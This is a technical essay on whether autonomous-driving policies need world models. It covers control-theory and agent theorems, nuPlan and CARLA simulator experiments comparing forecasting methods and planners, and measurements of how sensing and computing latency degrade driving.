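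Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator does need something worth calling a model. Information must arrive in stages, so that the regulator has to remember some of it. The regulator must be limited to storing as little as it needs, and later information must be able to give it any of many different tasks. The best regulator then remembers exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has observed. For example, a car that has seen a child run behind a parked lorry doesn't yet know whether it will have to pass the lorry, stop or turn, so it should remember how likely the child is to be there. This is a model of the part of the present scene that the car can't see. Wentworth's result doesn't require the car to store how the child will move next.

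Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop nearly all the premises. They count an agent as regulating well if it and its surroundings can stay within some set of good states indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always describe such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates consistently from what it senses. A car following the RSS safe-distance rule regulates well in this sense if the car in front keeps to its assumed limits, because a safe gap now guarantees a safe gap at the next step. An observer could say that the car "believes" its gap is safe.

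But the same theorem covers a doorstop, whose single belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They accept that every good regulator has a model in this sense, but not Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should therefore begin by building one. The theorem does not determine where a driving policy falls between the doorstop and the detective. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) takes a quantitative approach, comparing how far the outcomes can be compressed with the regulator and without it. It too concludes only that a successful regulator shares some information with the world it regulates.

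### The internal model principle

Control engineers have had a stricter result since the 1970s, the *internal model principle*. For example, to hold a car at exactly 30 m/s up a long, steady slope, cruise control has to supply extra engine power even when the speed error is zero, so it must store the extra amount. That stored number is a model of a constant slope. If the road rose and fell in a regular rhythm, the controller would have to generate the same rhythm.

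*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions of the principle's general form. The source of the disturbances must develop on its own, unaffected by the controller. The whole system must eventually enter the target states and stay there, wherever it starts. Once it is there, the controller must run without outside input. Each state of the source must occur with exactly one state of the whole system. Under these conditions, the controller's internal states develop in step with the source, as a simplified copy of it.

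The internal model principle assumes that the controller doesn't affect the source of the disturbances, but other drivers respond to what the car does. The principle also requires a controller that could run without sensor input once it is on target, whereas Brooks's robots depended on sensing all the time. Baltieri and colleagues note that this condition fails when there is noise and the target has a margin for error, which describes a car holding its lane in gusty wind. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025) adds that the principle allows no randomness and covers only the good states, so it doesn't describe how a car would recover from a bad one.

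The principle's definition of "model" is again too broad. Thobani argues that the suspension spring of a bicycle meets its criteria for an internal model of the ground, because the spring's length corresponds one to one to the height of the terrain under the wheel. But the spring makes no predictions, and Thobani would require a model to make predictions that represent parts of the world and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The principle doesn't show whether a controller that keeps sensing, as every self-driving car does, contains a model of that kind.

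### What a general agent's choices reveal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set out to answer Brooks directly, and proved that an agent can't become generally competent without learning a world model.

"General Agents Contain World Models" assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change. The agent sees the state completely and can reach any state from any other. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of each probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

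The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions based on it. A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, whose length is the goal's *depth*, and the agent may also have to choose between alternative sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

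The researchers then extract the probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, a car is indicating beside a gap in the next lane. When it starts to move over, the driver behind the gap lets it in with a probability of 0.7, which the researchers don't know. They ask the agent to repeat the manoeuvre 100 times and let it choose between two goals, being let in at most r times or more than r times. Its first action has to show which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" once r passes about 70. The researchers can work out the probability from this switching point without looking inside the network.

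The error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101, but could be as high as 0.22 at depth 11. The bound tightens as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals, so an agent needs an accurate model to be competent over long horizons.

For rare events, the error can exceed the probability itself. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry with a probability of 0.001 and the other numbers stay the same, the error could be nearly 0.005. Guaranteeing an error of at most half the probability would require goals of depth about 8,900. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence even if its policy contains almost no information about the rare events that cause many crashes.

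A second theorem covers agents whose goals must be met right after the first action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely success is.

Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction on a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for these agents. But the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and their error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

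### How much of this carries over to driving

Real traffic breaks several of these assumptions. A wrecked car can't return to the state it was in before the crash, and no car sees everything around it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The goals in that proof set no deadline, so an optimal agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world.

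The bigger gap is in the variety of goals. A driving policy receives a route and one standard of good driving. It is never given a goal such as being let in by other drivers at most 70 times out of 100 when it changes lanes. A policy that changes lanes whenever the chance of being let in is above one half would behave the same in a town where 70% of drivers give way as in one where 90% do, so its choices would show only that the chance is above one half.

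A value function contains somewhat more information about the world than a policy does. For a given state and action with m possible next states, the Bellman equation puts one constraint on m unknown probabilities, which must also add up to 1. One value function therefore determines the probabilities only if there are at most two possible next states. With more, determining them takes m − 1 value functions for sufficiently different rewards. This also helps explain why a general agent needs a fuller model than a specialist.

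So driving falls between the two theorems. Braking and overtaking play out over many steps, so the exemption for immediate outcomes does not apply, but driving involves far too few goals to require a complete model. Variety of circumstances may matter more. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model of them. Richens and colleagues show that such adaptation takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar surroundings. A car that drives well on ice, through roadworks and in countries it has never visited comes close to meeting the condition in the 2024 proof, unlike a fleet that stays in a few mapped districts in good weather.

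These results show what information a policy contains but not how the policy uses it. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not establish that an agent plans with its model. A general agent could be an enormous lookup table from states and goals to actions, with no part that computes a forecast, and Richens and colleagues could still extract the probabilities from it. Every theorem here is therefore compatible with the claim that a car needs no *explicit* model, which is close to what Brooks argued.

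A policy that doesn't overtake when a car is coming but does when the road is clear must contain some information about what oncoming cars do, which makes it harder to claim that a car needs no model at all. That information may be far less than a world model, and the theorems don't establish how much there is. Researchers can find out only by examining particular policies, either their choices or the activity inside the network.

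### Twenty hours of practice

Learning a policy may require a world model even if the finished policy contains very little of one. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this case in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He observed that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while machines with vastly more practice were still less reliable than people. He attributed this to the world model the teenager already has, acquired largely by observation since infancy. She knows that a car going too fast round a bend will skid, whereas a reinforcement learner may need thousands of trials to find out.

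Some machines have become much more reliable since 2022, but the gap in practice remains very large. Researchers at Apple trained one policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play in the Gigaflow simulator.

The comparison makes the teenager look like a faster learner than she is, though, because by 17 she has been awake for about 100,000 hours and has spent many of them walking, cycling and riding in cars. LeCun would agree, since he thinks her world model comes from that experience. But she can also already recognise vehicles, judge distances and use her hands skilfully, which would speed up her learning even if she predicted nothing. Learning to drive in 20 hours therefore doesn't by itself show whether her world model or these other abilities made the difference.

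A teenager is still not a good driver after 20 hours of practice. Newly licensed teenagers crash several times as often per kilometre as experienced adults, and one of the skills they lack is spotting hazards early. Childhood apparently doesn't supply the whole model of the world that a driver needs, and much of the foresight that matters in traffic seems to come from time on the road.

LeCun's argument does show that learning from one's own mistakes without a model takes repeated mistakes. In the overtaking example, the value function marked state A as bad only after three crashes. No company can collect such experience on public roads, so reinforcement learning for driving relies on simulators. A simulator is a model of traffic, whether programmers wrote it or a network learned it. Imitation learning avoids the crashes, but its recordings contain few recoveries from dangerous positions.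 The argument therefore supports the need for a world model in training much more than the need for one on board the car. LeCun's own design allows for a car without one on board, because the agent plans with its world model when a situation is new and uses the results to train a reactive policy that can later handle the same situation without planning.

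## Simulator tests that replace the forecast with a simpler one

LeCun's argument is about training, but researchers can measure in a simulator whether a car also gains from forecasting while it drives. They change only the forecaster and keep the planner and everything else the same, so any difference in the driving comes from the forecasts. They usually compare a trained network with a constant-velocity forecast, and sometimes with the true future, which is known in advance when the simulator replays recorded traffic. If the car drives as well with constant velocity as with the trained network, better forecasts help that planner little in that traffic.

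### How nuPlan scores a drive

Most of these tests use *nuPlan*, a benchmark from the driverless-car company Motional that Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues proposed in 2021. It contains about 1,300 hours of recorded human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Each test scene starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds. Ten times a second, the planner receives a detailed map and the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, and it returns a planned path. A fixed controller then drives the simulated car along that path.

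In the non-reactive version, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive version, the other vehicles obey the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap it tries to keep. The constant a is its maximum acceleration, and δ sets how gradually the acceleration decreases as v approaches v₀. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both versions because, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), they are often uncooperative and therefore hard to model.

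Scores run from 0 to 100, or from 0 to 1 in some papers. The score for a scene is a weighted average of time to collision, progress, comfort and compliance with the speed limit. The benchmark multiplies this average by penalties for causing a collision, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or making no progress, and most of these penalties reduce the scene's score to zero. In a test of 50 scenes, one collision therefore lowers the overall score by up to two points out of 100.

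Developers of forecasters use a different measure, the *average displacement error* (ADE):

ADE = (1/T) · Σ √((xₜ − x̂ₜ)² + (yₜ − ŷₜ)²)

The average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the forecast positions (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ) and the true positions (xₜ, yₜ) over T time steps. For a van braking at 3 m/s², a constant-velocity forecast has an ADE of about 4.5 m over three seconds. Many networks output several possible paths, and researchers commonly count only the error of the best of six. This makes the forecasts look more useful than they are on the road, where a planner can't identify the best path in advance. The ADE also gives an error about the van ahead the same weight as an equal error about a car turning off into a side street.

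### Computing time and changed traffic

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight forecasters in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded city traffic. One assumed constant velocity and another constant acceleration. Two others, KNN and S-KNN, looked up the most similar recorded paths. The remaining four were neural networks trained on data from the same simulator. Each experiment tested every forecaster in 50 scenes. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness, each scaled between the best and worst results, so it is useful only for comparing forecasters.

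DESPOT, the more capable of the two planners, samples possible futures and calls the forecaster repeatedly before it picks an action. Tran and colleagues varied how much computing time it had. Each simulation step moved the traffic forward by about a thirtieth of a second, but the simulator waited for the planner for a thirtieth of a second (labelled 30 Hz), a third of a second (3 Hz) or a full second (1 Hz). Only the 30 Hz setting is real time. At 1 Hz, the car observes the traffic just as often in simulated time but has thirty times as long to plan.

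| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Score at 30 Hz | Score at 3 Hz | Score at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (network) | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| S-LSTM (network) | 14 ms | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT (network) | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN (network) | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
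| KNN | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
| S-KNN | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

In real time, DESPOT could call HiVT only once per step but the constant-velocity formula about thirty times. When DESPOT had a full second, HiVT's deficit shrank from 0.137 to 0.008. Most of the deficit therefore came from computing time, which faster chips have made less of a problem since 2023. But even with more time, the best network beat constant velocity by only 0.005 and did not beat constant acceleration. The task may explain part of this result, because the planner controlled only the car's speed along a given 50-metre path, and such decisions have a short horizon.

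The other cause is that a forecaster changes the traffic it has to predict. Suppose it predicts that a merging driver will cut in, so the car slows down. This widens the gap, and the driver takes it. If the forecaster had predicted that she would wait, the car would have kept its speed and she would have waited. Each forecast comes true if the car acts on it, but a recording contains only one of the two outcomes, so a test against the recording would count the other forecast as an error.

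Tran and colleagues therefore measured the ADE twice, once on recorded data and once in the simulator while the car drove with each forecaster. The error on recorded data had no significant relation to driving performance, and with DESPOT the car tended to drive better with forecasters that had larger errors. The error measured during driving correlated much more strongly with performance. They calculated that this effect accounts for 77% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving performance with the simpler planner and 70% with DESPOT. These percentages are rough because each correlation uses only eight forecasters.

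### A rule-based planner with a constant-velocity forecast

In the same year, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) won the nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams with a planner built mostly on hand-written rules. They describe it in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. The part that drives the car, PDM-Closed, works as follows:

1. It finds the centre line of the lane that leads along the route.
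2. It forecasts all other road users at constant velocity.
3. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions in the lane, using the IDM formula to control the distance to the car ahead.
4. It simulates the first four seconds of each candidate and scores it for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules.
5. It drives the best candidate, or brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

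The table shows results on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds.

| Planner | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Closed without the forecast | 86 | not reported |
| IDM formula alone | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN, the best learned planner | 72 | 64 |
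| PDM-Open, a small network that ignores all other road users | 54 | 86 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 80 | 100 |

Removing the constant-velocity forecast lowered the score by six points and saved almost no computing time, so the forecast was worth having. Over 1,118 scenes, a drop that large is far more than a few unlucky collisions would cause. Still, the version with no forecast scored 14 points more than the best learned planner in the comparison, so most of these scenes can be driven with very little foresight.

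The rule-based planner has advantages in the simulator that it would lack on a real road. Its internal scoring closely resembles the benchmark's, and in the reactive version the surrounding vehicles follow the same IDM formula that the planner uses to generate its candidate paths. The planner never changes lanes, but this matters in few of the benchmark's scenes. The human driver's recorded path scores only 80 in reactive traffic, because the simulated vehicles don't behave as the real ones around that driver did.

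Open-loop accuracy can be very misleading. PDM-Open had the best score of any planner in the open-loop column, although it had no information about other traffic, and it drove badly. Dauner and colleagues show a scene in which it extrapolates its own small errors until the car leaves the road. PDM-Open was predicting the car's own path, but Tran and colleagues found a similar mismatch between accuracy and driving quality for forecasts of other road users.

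On Val14, the ranking has changed little since. *RAD-LAD* (2026) lists reactive-traffic scores of 92.31 for a new rule-based planner, 92.12 for PDM-Closed and 83.31 for the best planner in its learned category. That comparison leaves out self-play policies such as Gigaflow's, which has no forecasting module and also did well on nuPlan.

### What perfect foresight is worth

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) selected 50 nuPlan scenes in which forecasts should matter. In each, the car and another road user were on course to reach the same point within three seconds of each other, for example at a merge, junction or pedestrian crossing. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so the researchers could give the planner their true future paths as a perfect forecast.

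The tests compared two planners. The simple one plans a single path around the most probable forecast for each road user. The other keeps several plans, each suited to different forecasts. These plans are identical for the first moments, so the car can wait to choose between them until the other driver's intention becomes clearer. The extrapolation forecasts below use only a road user's present motion, either assuming constant velocity or offering six variants that add slight turns, acceleration and braking. The error is the ADE of the forecaster's best path, measured during the simulated drives.

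| Forecaster | Error | Simple planner: score (collisions) | Contingency planner: score (collisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 m | 0.746 (12%) | 0.881 (2%) |
| MTR, 65 million parameters | 0.94 m | 0.697 (12%) | 0.818 (8%) |
| MTR-Mini, 9 million parameters | 0.98 m | 0.697 (16%) | 0.850 (2%) |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 0.654 (14%) | 0.837 (6%) |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 0.585 (14%) | 0.790 (8%) |
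| Extrapolation | 2.93 m (constant velocity), 1.52 m (six variants) | 0.697 (18%) | 0.748 (4%) |

With the simple planner, perfect forecasts scored 0.049 higher than extrapolation, and no learned forecaster beat extrapolation. With the contingency planner, perfect forecasts scored 0.133 higher, and MTR-Mini achieved about three quarters of that gain. Switching to the contingency planner while still extrapolating helped about as much as giving the simple planner perfect forecasts (0.748 versus 0.746).

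With a perfect forecast, the contingency planner still scored 0.135 more than the simple one. A perfect forecast contains only one future, so the planner has nothing to hedge against. At least part of its advantage must therefore come from something other than its contingency plans, perhaps from how it searches for a free corridor through traffic.

Perfect foresight did little to reduce the contingency planner's collisions. The planner had one collision in 50 scenes with perfect foresight and two with extrapolated forecasts. That difference accounts for at most 0.02 of the 0.133 gap, and the rest comes from other parts of the score. With extrapolated forecasts, the car drove more slowly, averaging 7.9 m/s instead of 8.6, and its acceleration changed more abruptly. In these scenes, then, the planner stayed safe with poor forecasts mostly by being cautious.

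Fifty scenes are too few to rank the networks. The contingency planner caused four collisions when it used the large MTR and one when it used the small MTR, and this difference alone could explain the small one's higher score. The more reliable finding is that forecasting error predicts driving quality poorly once the error is small. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the contingency planner kept driving well until the average error reached about 1.3 m.

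With the simple planner, the steadiness of the forecast also mattered. AutoBot's most probable path often jumped between manoeuvres from one cycle to the next, so the planner kept changing its plan and drove jerkily. A constant-velocity forecast changes little between cycles. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between steadiness and driving performance, perhaps because their planners worked differently.

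In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested three systems that combine forecasting and planning in trained networks. They ran each system with its own forecasts, with perfect ones and with none, and perfect forecasts did not improve the driving. In one scene, a planner hit a crossing pedestrian when given her exact future path, but avoided her when it used its own inaccurate forecast. These planners had trained with imperfect forecasts, so they may never have learned to rely on forecasts. So when better forecasts don't help, the reason can lie in the planner as much as in the traffic.

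*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports something closer to the opposite, that the implicit forecasts inside driving networks affect their plans. The researchers trained simple linear read-outs, called probes, to recover what the networks expected other vehicles to do. When they replaced a wrong expectation with the correct one, the planned path often moved back on course, and fewer of the plans they read out led to collisions. The forecasts were weakest in near-collisions, where the networks attended to the dangerous vehicle too late. The intervention improved plans inside the network, which is weaker evidence than improved driving.

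### When replanning faster makes driving worse

The third premise of the argument for reacting is that the car can correct an error at the next cycle. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) tested what happens when a learned model replans more often. The network predicts the car's own path for the next six seconds, and the simulated car follows that path until the next prediction, so the network works as a policy.

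They trained one version open-loop, on recorded driving only, and added closed-loop training for the other. In closed-loop training, the network predicts a path, the simulator moves the car two seconds along it, and the network predicts again from there. Training penalises the distance from the human driver's path, so the network learns to recover from its own errors. During these simulations, a second part of the network moves about half of the other vehicles so that they react to the car while heading for their recorded destinations. The rest move as they did in the recording.

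The tests used nuScenes and drone recordings of busy junctions from the DeepScenario dataset. The table gives the share of six-second drives that ended in a collision.

| Time between plans | nuScenes, open-loop training | nuScenes, closed-loop training | Frankfurt junction, open-loop training | Frankfurt junction, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s (no replanning) | 2.98% | 2.91% | 1.43% | 1.31% |
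| 2 s | 2.49% | 2.18% | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% | 14.04% | 5.81% |

Closed-loop training reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% at the Frankfurt junction, with replanning every second in both cases. At the junction, the open-loop version collided about ten times as often when it replanned every half second as when it did not replan at all. Like other policies trained by imitation, it drifted, because each new plan started from a position caused by its earlier errors. A policy can use a new observation to correct an error only if it has learned how to respond. PDM-Closed replans ten times a second without this problem, probably because it generates every new candidate path from the lane's centre line.

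Closed-loop training improved the network, but at the junction it still collided more than four times as often when it planned every half second as when it planned every three seconds or more. The test may exaggerate this difference because the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. A single long prediction close to the human driver's path was therefore almost certain to be safe, while a car that strayed from that path met traffic that did not react to it. Half a second is also a long interval for a car that senses ten times a second or more, and the trend at higher planning rates is unknown.

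Yadav and Meisen also compared training with reactive vehicles and training with recorded ones. On nuScenes, reactive vehicles gave better results at most replanning rates but worse results at the fastest. An even mixture of the two worked best overall. Reactive vehicles helped most during the first second of a drive, while recorded ones helped after four seconds, when the reactive vehicles may have become too passive.

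### Merging and changing lanes

Drivers who merge into dense traffic rely on other people making room. *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* (Villaflor, Yang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of predicting that response. Each version of the system attempted ten merging situations in CARLA 20 times each, with different traffic. Two versions shared the same trained network and planning procedure. One forecast the other cars once and held those forecasts fixed while it compared its own options. The other planned with a world model, in this report's terms, updating the forecasts step by step for each option so that it could predict that a driver would slow down if the car moved over.

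The version with reactive forecasts merged successfully in 96.5% of attempts, compared with 78.3% for the version with fixed forecasts. Nearly all of the difference came from the car getting stuck waiting, which happened in 20.5% of attempts with fixed forecasts and 2.2% with reactive ones. Crashes ended about 1% of attempts in both versions. A car that can't predict that others will yield sees no safe gap, so it stays where it is. Roboticists call this the *frozen robot problem*. More frequent sensing doesn't solve it, because the gap appears only after the car has begun to move. The simulated drivers followed a fairly simple controller that tends to yield, so real traffic may be harder to predict.

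The results are less clear on nuPlan scenes. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues built SPDM by extending PDM-Closed to propose lane changes too, while keeping its constant-velocity forecasts. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then added learned forecasts. Its system, BIBeR, starts with five forecast paths for each nearby vehicle and 128 candidate paths for the car. Over ten rounds, it raises or lowers the weight of each vehicle's paths according to how well they suit that vehicle, given what the others are likely to do. This lets the car plan for others adapting to it.

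The test ran the planners on 30 lane-change scenes from interPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes altered by hand to make them harder. The surrounding vehicles followed either the IDM formula or SMART, a network trained to imitate human drivers.

| Planner | Forecasts | Score with IDM traffic | Score with SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, no lane changes | constant velocity | 61.55 | 54.06 |
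| SPDM, with lane changes | constant velocity | 84.07 | 63.40 |
| BIBeR, with lane changes | learned, adapting to each other | 84.53 | 70.03 |

With IDM traffic, proposing lane changes added more than 22 points, while the learned forecasts added less than one. In that test BIBeR also used constant-velocity forecasts to discard unsafe candidates, and it scored 81.17 without those forecasts. With SMART traffic, lane changes added about 9 points and the learned forecasts nearly 7. The test had only 30 scenes, so two scenes going from complete failure to a perfect score would account for the 7 points, and the evidence for learned forecasts is weak.

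The same forecasts made driving slightly worse in ordinary scenes with SMART traffic, where BIBeR scored 87.36 on Val14 against 88.53 for SPDM. Over a horizon of 0.1 seconds, the time until the next plan, assuming constant velocity was more accurate than the learned forecaster in every kind of traffic tested. This agrees with the earlier calculation for the braking van. Learned forecasts help only when the car has to commit to a manoeuvre that lasts several seconds and depends on other drivers.

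BIBeR's computing time would be a problem on the road. A full run took about a quarter of a second, but the benchmark requires a new plan every tenth of a second. A real car would have to act on older plans, and experiments with added delay can measure the consequences.

### How far the simulated traffic decides the result

The value of a forecast depends on how predictable the other road users are, which in a simulator is up to the designers. IDM vehicles stay on the centre line and mostly hold a steady speed, so constant velocity predicts them well. Recorded vehicles repeat what human drivers did, so they move realistically, but they don't react to the car being tested and will drive into it if it isn't where the human driver was. Dauner and colleagues note that replayed traffic therefore looks far too aggressive and IDM traffic far too passive.

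Changing the simulated traffic can reverse the ranking of planners. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM vehicles in a set of difficult nuPlan scenes with learned ones. PDM-Closed fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while PlanTF, a planner trained by imitation that uses no separate forecasts, rose from 60.34 to 73.41. But when Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues put SMART vehicles into the difficult scenes of the same benchmark, PDM-Closed scored 73.99 and PlanTF only 57.50. Both groups used learned traffic to make the simulation more realistic, but their results ranked the two planners in opposite order.

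*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also varies how the surrounding cars drive. One planner, based on the SMART network, scored 38 among recorded human drivers, 24 among aggressive simulated drivers and 10 among cautious ones. These differences are much larger than a gain of a few points from a better forecaster, so researchers would need to see that gain in several kinds of traffic before attributing it to the forecaster.

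All these simulators also give the planner exact positions and velocities, which probably favours the constant-velocity forecast. That forecast multiplies any error in measured speed by the length of the horizon. Two camera frames a tenth of a second apart can produce an error of 1.4 m/s, which becomes a position error of 5.6 m over the four seconds that PDM-Closed simulates. A learned forecaster that receives one or two seconds of past motion can average out some of this noise. Tran and colleagues accept that perfect perception can't represent the complexity of real driving, and they suggest repeating the tests with raw sensor data.

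## Experiments on sensing delay, frame rate and memory

The information a real car acts on is out of date as well as noisy, and the argument for reacting depends on the delay being short. Researchers have measured this delay and lengthened it to find out when driving fails.

### Where the time goes

Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, divide the time a driving computer takes to react into three parts, to which the brakes and steering add a fourth:

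latency = waiting for the next frame + computing + queueing + actuation

If a pedestrian steps out just after a camera takes a picture, the camera can't capture it until the next frame. That delay is up to 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, and up to 100 milliseconds for a lidar that scans ten times a second.

Computing usually takes longer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed three months of road tests by the driverless-car company Pony.ai. Perception accounted for 74% of the computer's response time, and most of that was spent on lidar data.

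Queueing occurs when data are ready before the program that uses them next. In Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, the planner can't keep up with cameras that deliver 20 to 30 images a second, so Apollo merges its sensor results only ten times a second, in step with the lidar. An object that only a camera has detected waits for the next merge. The detector also passes on no results until it has processed every object in the image, so processing parked cars delays the result for a car that is cutting in.

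Actuation time is how long the machinery takes to carry out a command. The simulated car measured in *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes 0.1 seconds to apply its brakes fully and 0.4 seconds to turn its wheels from straight ahead to full lock. Real steering can be much slower. In *DrivingBench* (2026), language models drove a Toyota Corolla whose power steering took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a change of direction while the car was rolling, and 4.0 seconds from a standstill.

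Computing latency can be much longer than its average. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 74 milliseconds in their baseline system and a worst case of 203. Latency in Apollo rose with the number of vehicles nearby, because each one adds computation. Zhao and colleagues likewise found the longest delays in heavy traffic and near-accidents, and a Pony.ai car had to brake hard several times because lidar perception was late. Latency therefore tends to be longest when the car most needs to react quickly. Liu and colleagues reduced their system's latency to 52 milliseconds on average and 124 at worst with changes that included processing urgent objects first.

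### Machines and people

At Formula Student UK AI, a competition for driverless racing cars, student teams add their own sensors, computers and software to a standard vehicle. The Oxford Brookes University team's software had an end-to-end latency of 277 milliseconds in 2025. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) compares this with 600 to 700 milliseconds for people driving a car. In simple tests of pressing a button on seeing a signal, elite racing drivers take about 330 milliseconds and other people about 370 milliseconds.

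The comparison is loose because the team's software has to recognise coloured cones on an otherwise empty track, in a competition where the cars reach about 30 km/h. A person's reaction time also depends heavily on what they expect, and a racing driver who knows the track may have prepared the response in advance. Preparation may also explain why people remain competitive despite slower reactions. At Formula Student Germany, a related competition, drivers circle a marked course at the limit of grip. In 2025 the three best driverless cars there were on average 6.6% slower than the three best human-driven ones, compared with 70% slower in 2019.

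Delay varies far more among driving networks than it does between the Oxford Brookes software and a person. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) timed a range of public models on the same graphics card. The table shows some of them with their NAVSIM scores, which run from 0 to 100. Vision-language-action models are driving networks built on language models that also process images.

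| Network | Type | Median computing time | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | end-to-end, cameras and lidar | 69 ms | 83.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | end-to-end, cameras and lidar | 85 ms | 88.1 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | world model | 485 ms | 90.3 |
| DriveVA | world model | 947 ms | 91.2 |
| AutoVLA | vision-language-action | 1,249 ms | 89.4 |
| Curious-VLA | vision-language-action | 4,067 ms | 89.8 |

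The highest-scoring networks on NAVSIM are slow, but the benchmark doesn't penalise the delay because the recorded traffic doesn't advance while they compute. Computing time is also only a lower bound on latency. On a full-size car, one model took 1.5 seconds from camera frame to finished plan. When Huang and colleagues tried the models in that car, neither of the two highest-scoring candidates completed a trip. The highest-scoring candidate that met the latency limit passed four trips out of five.

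### Adding delay on purpose

The figure of around 150 milliseconds for a sudden collapse comes from Qitao Weng and Heechul Yun's work on a driving network that accepts images at several resolutions. They used a small network that turns one camera image and the car's speed into steering, throttle and brake commands. In the CARLA simulator, it drove two routes in each of two towns, one of which was used in training. Each route had three levels of traffic, from none to 20 vehicles and about 27 pedestrians, for 12 runs per setting. To add delay, they made the car keep applying its previous command for a set time before the new one took effect. They report no driving speeds.

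| Added delay | Routes completed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| up to 100 ms | 92–100% | 0–25% |
| 150 ms (full-resolution version) | 92% | 58% |
| 200 ms | 0–8% | 83–100% |

Late braking can't explain such a steep drop. At 14 m/s, another 50 milliseconds of delay adds 0.7 m to the stopping distance, yet in the full-resolution version it raised the number of runs with a collision from one of twelve to seven of twelve. It also raised the average number of lane-line crossings per route from about 10 to 67, so the car was probably weaving.

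A simple model shows how delay causes weaving. Suppose a car is a distance y from the centre of its lane and steers back at a rate proportional to the offset it saw τ seconds ago:

dy/dt = −k · y(t − τ)

The offset dies away as long as k·τ is less than π/2, about 1.57. Above that, corrections arrive so late that each overshoot is larger than the last. A car with k = 5 per second can tolerate a latency of 0.31 seconds, and one with k = 10 only 0.16. The same steering movement carries a faster car sideways more quickly, so k rises with speed and the tolerable latency falls. Real steering is more complicated, because it changes the car's heading before its position, but the abrupt threshold is the same kind of effect.

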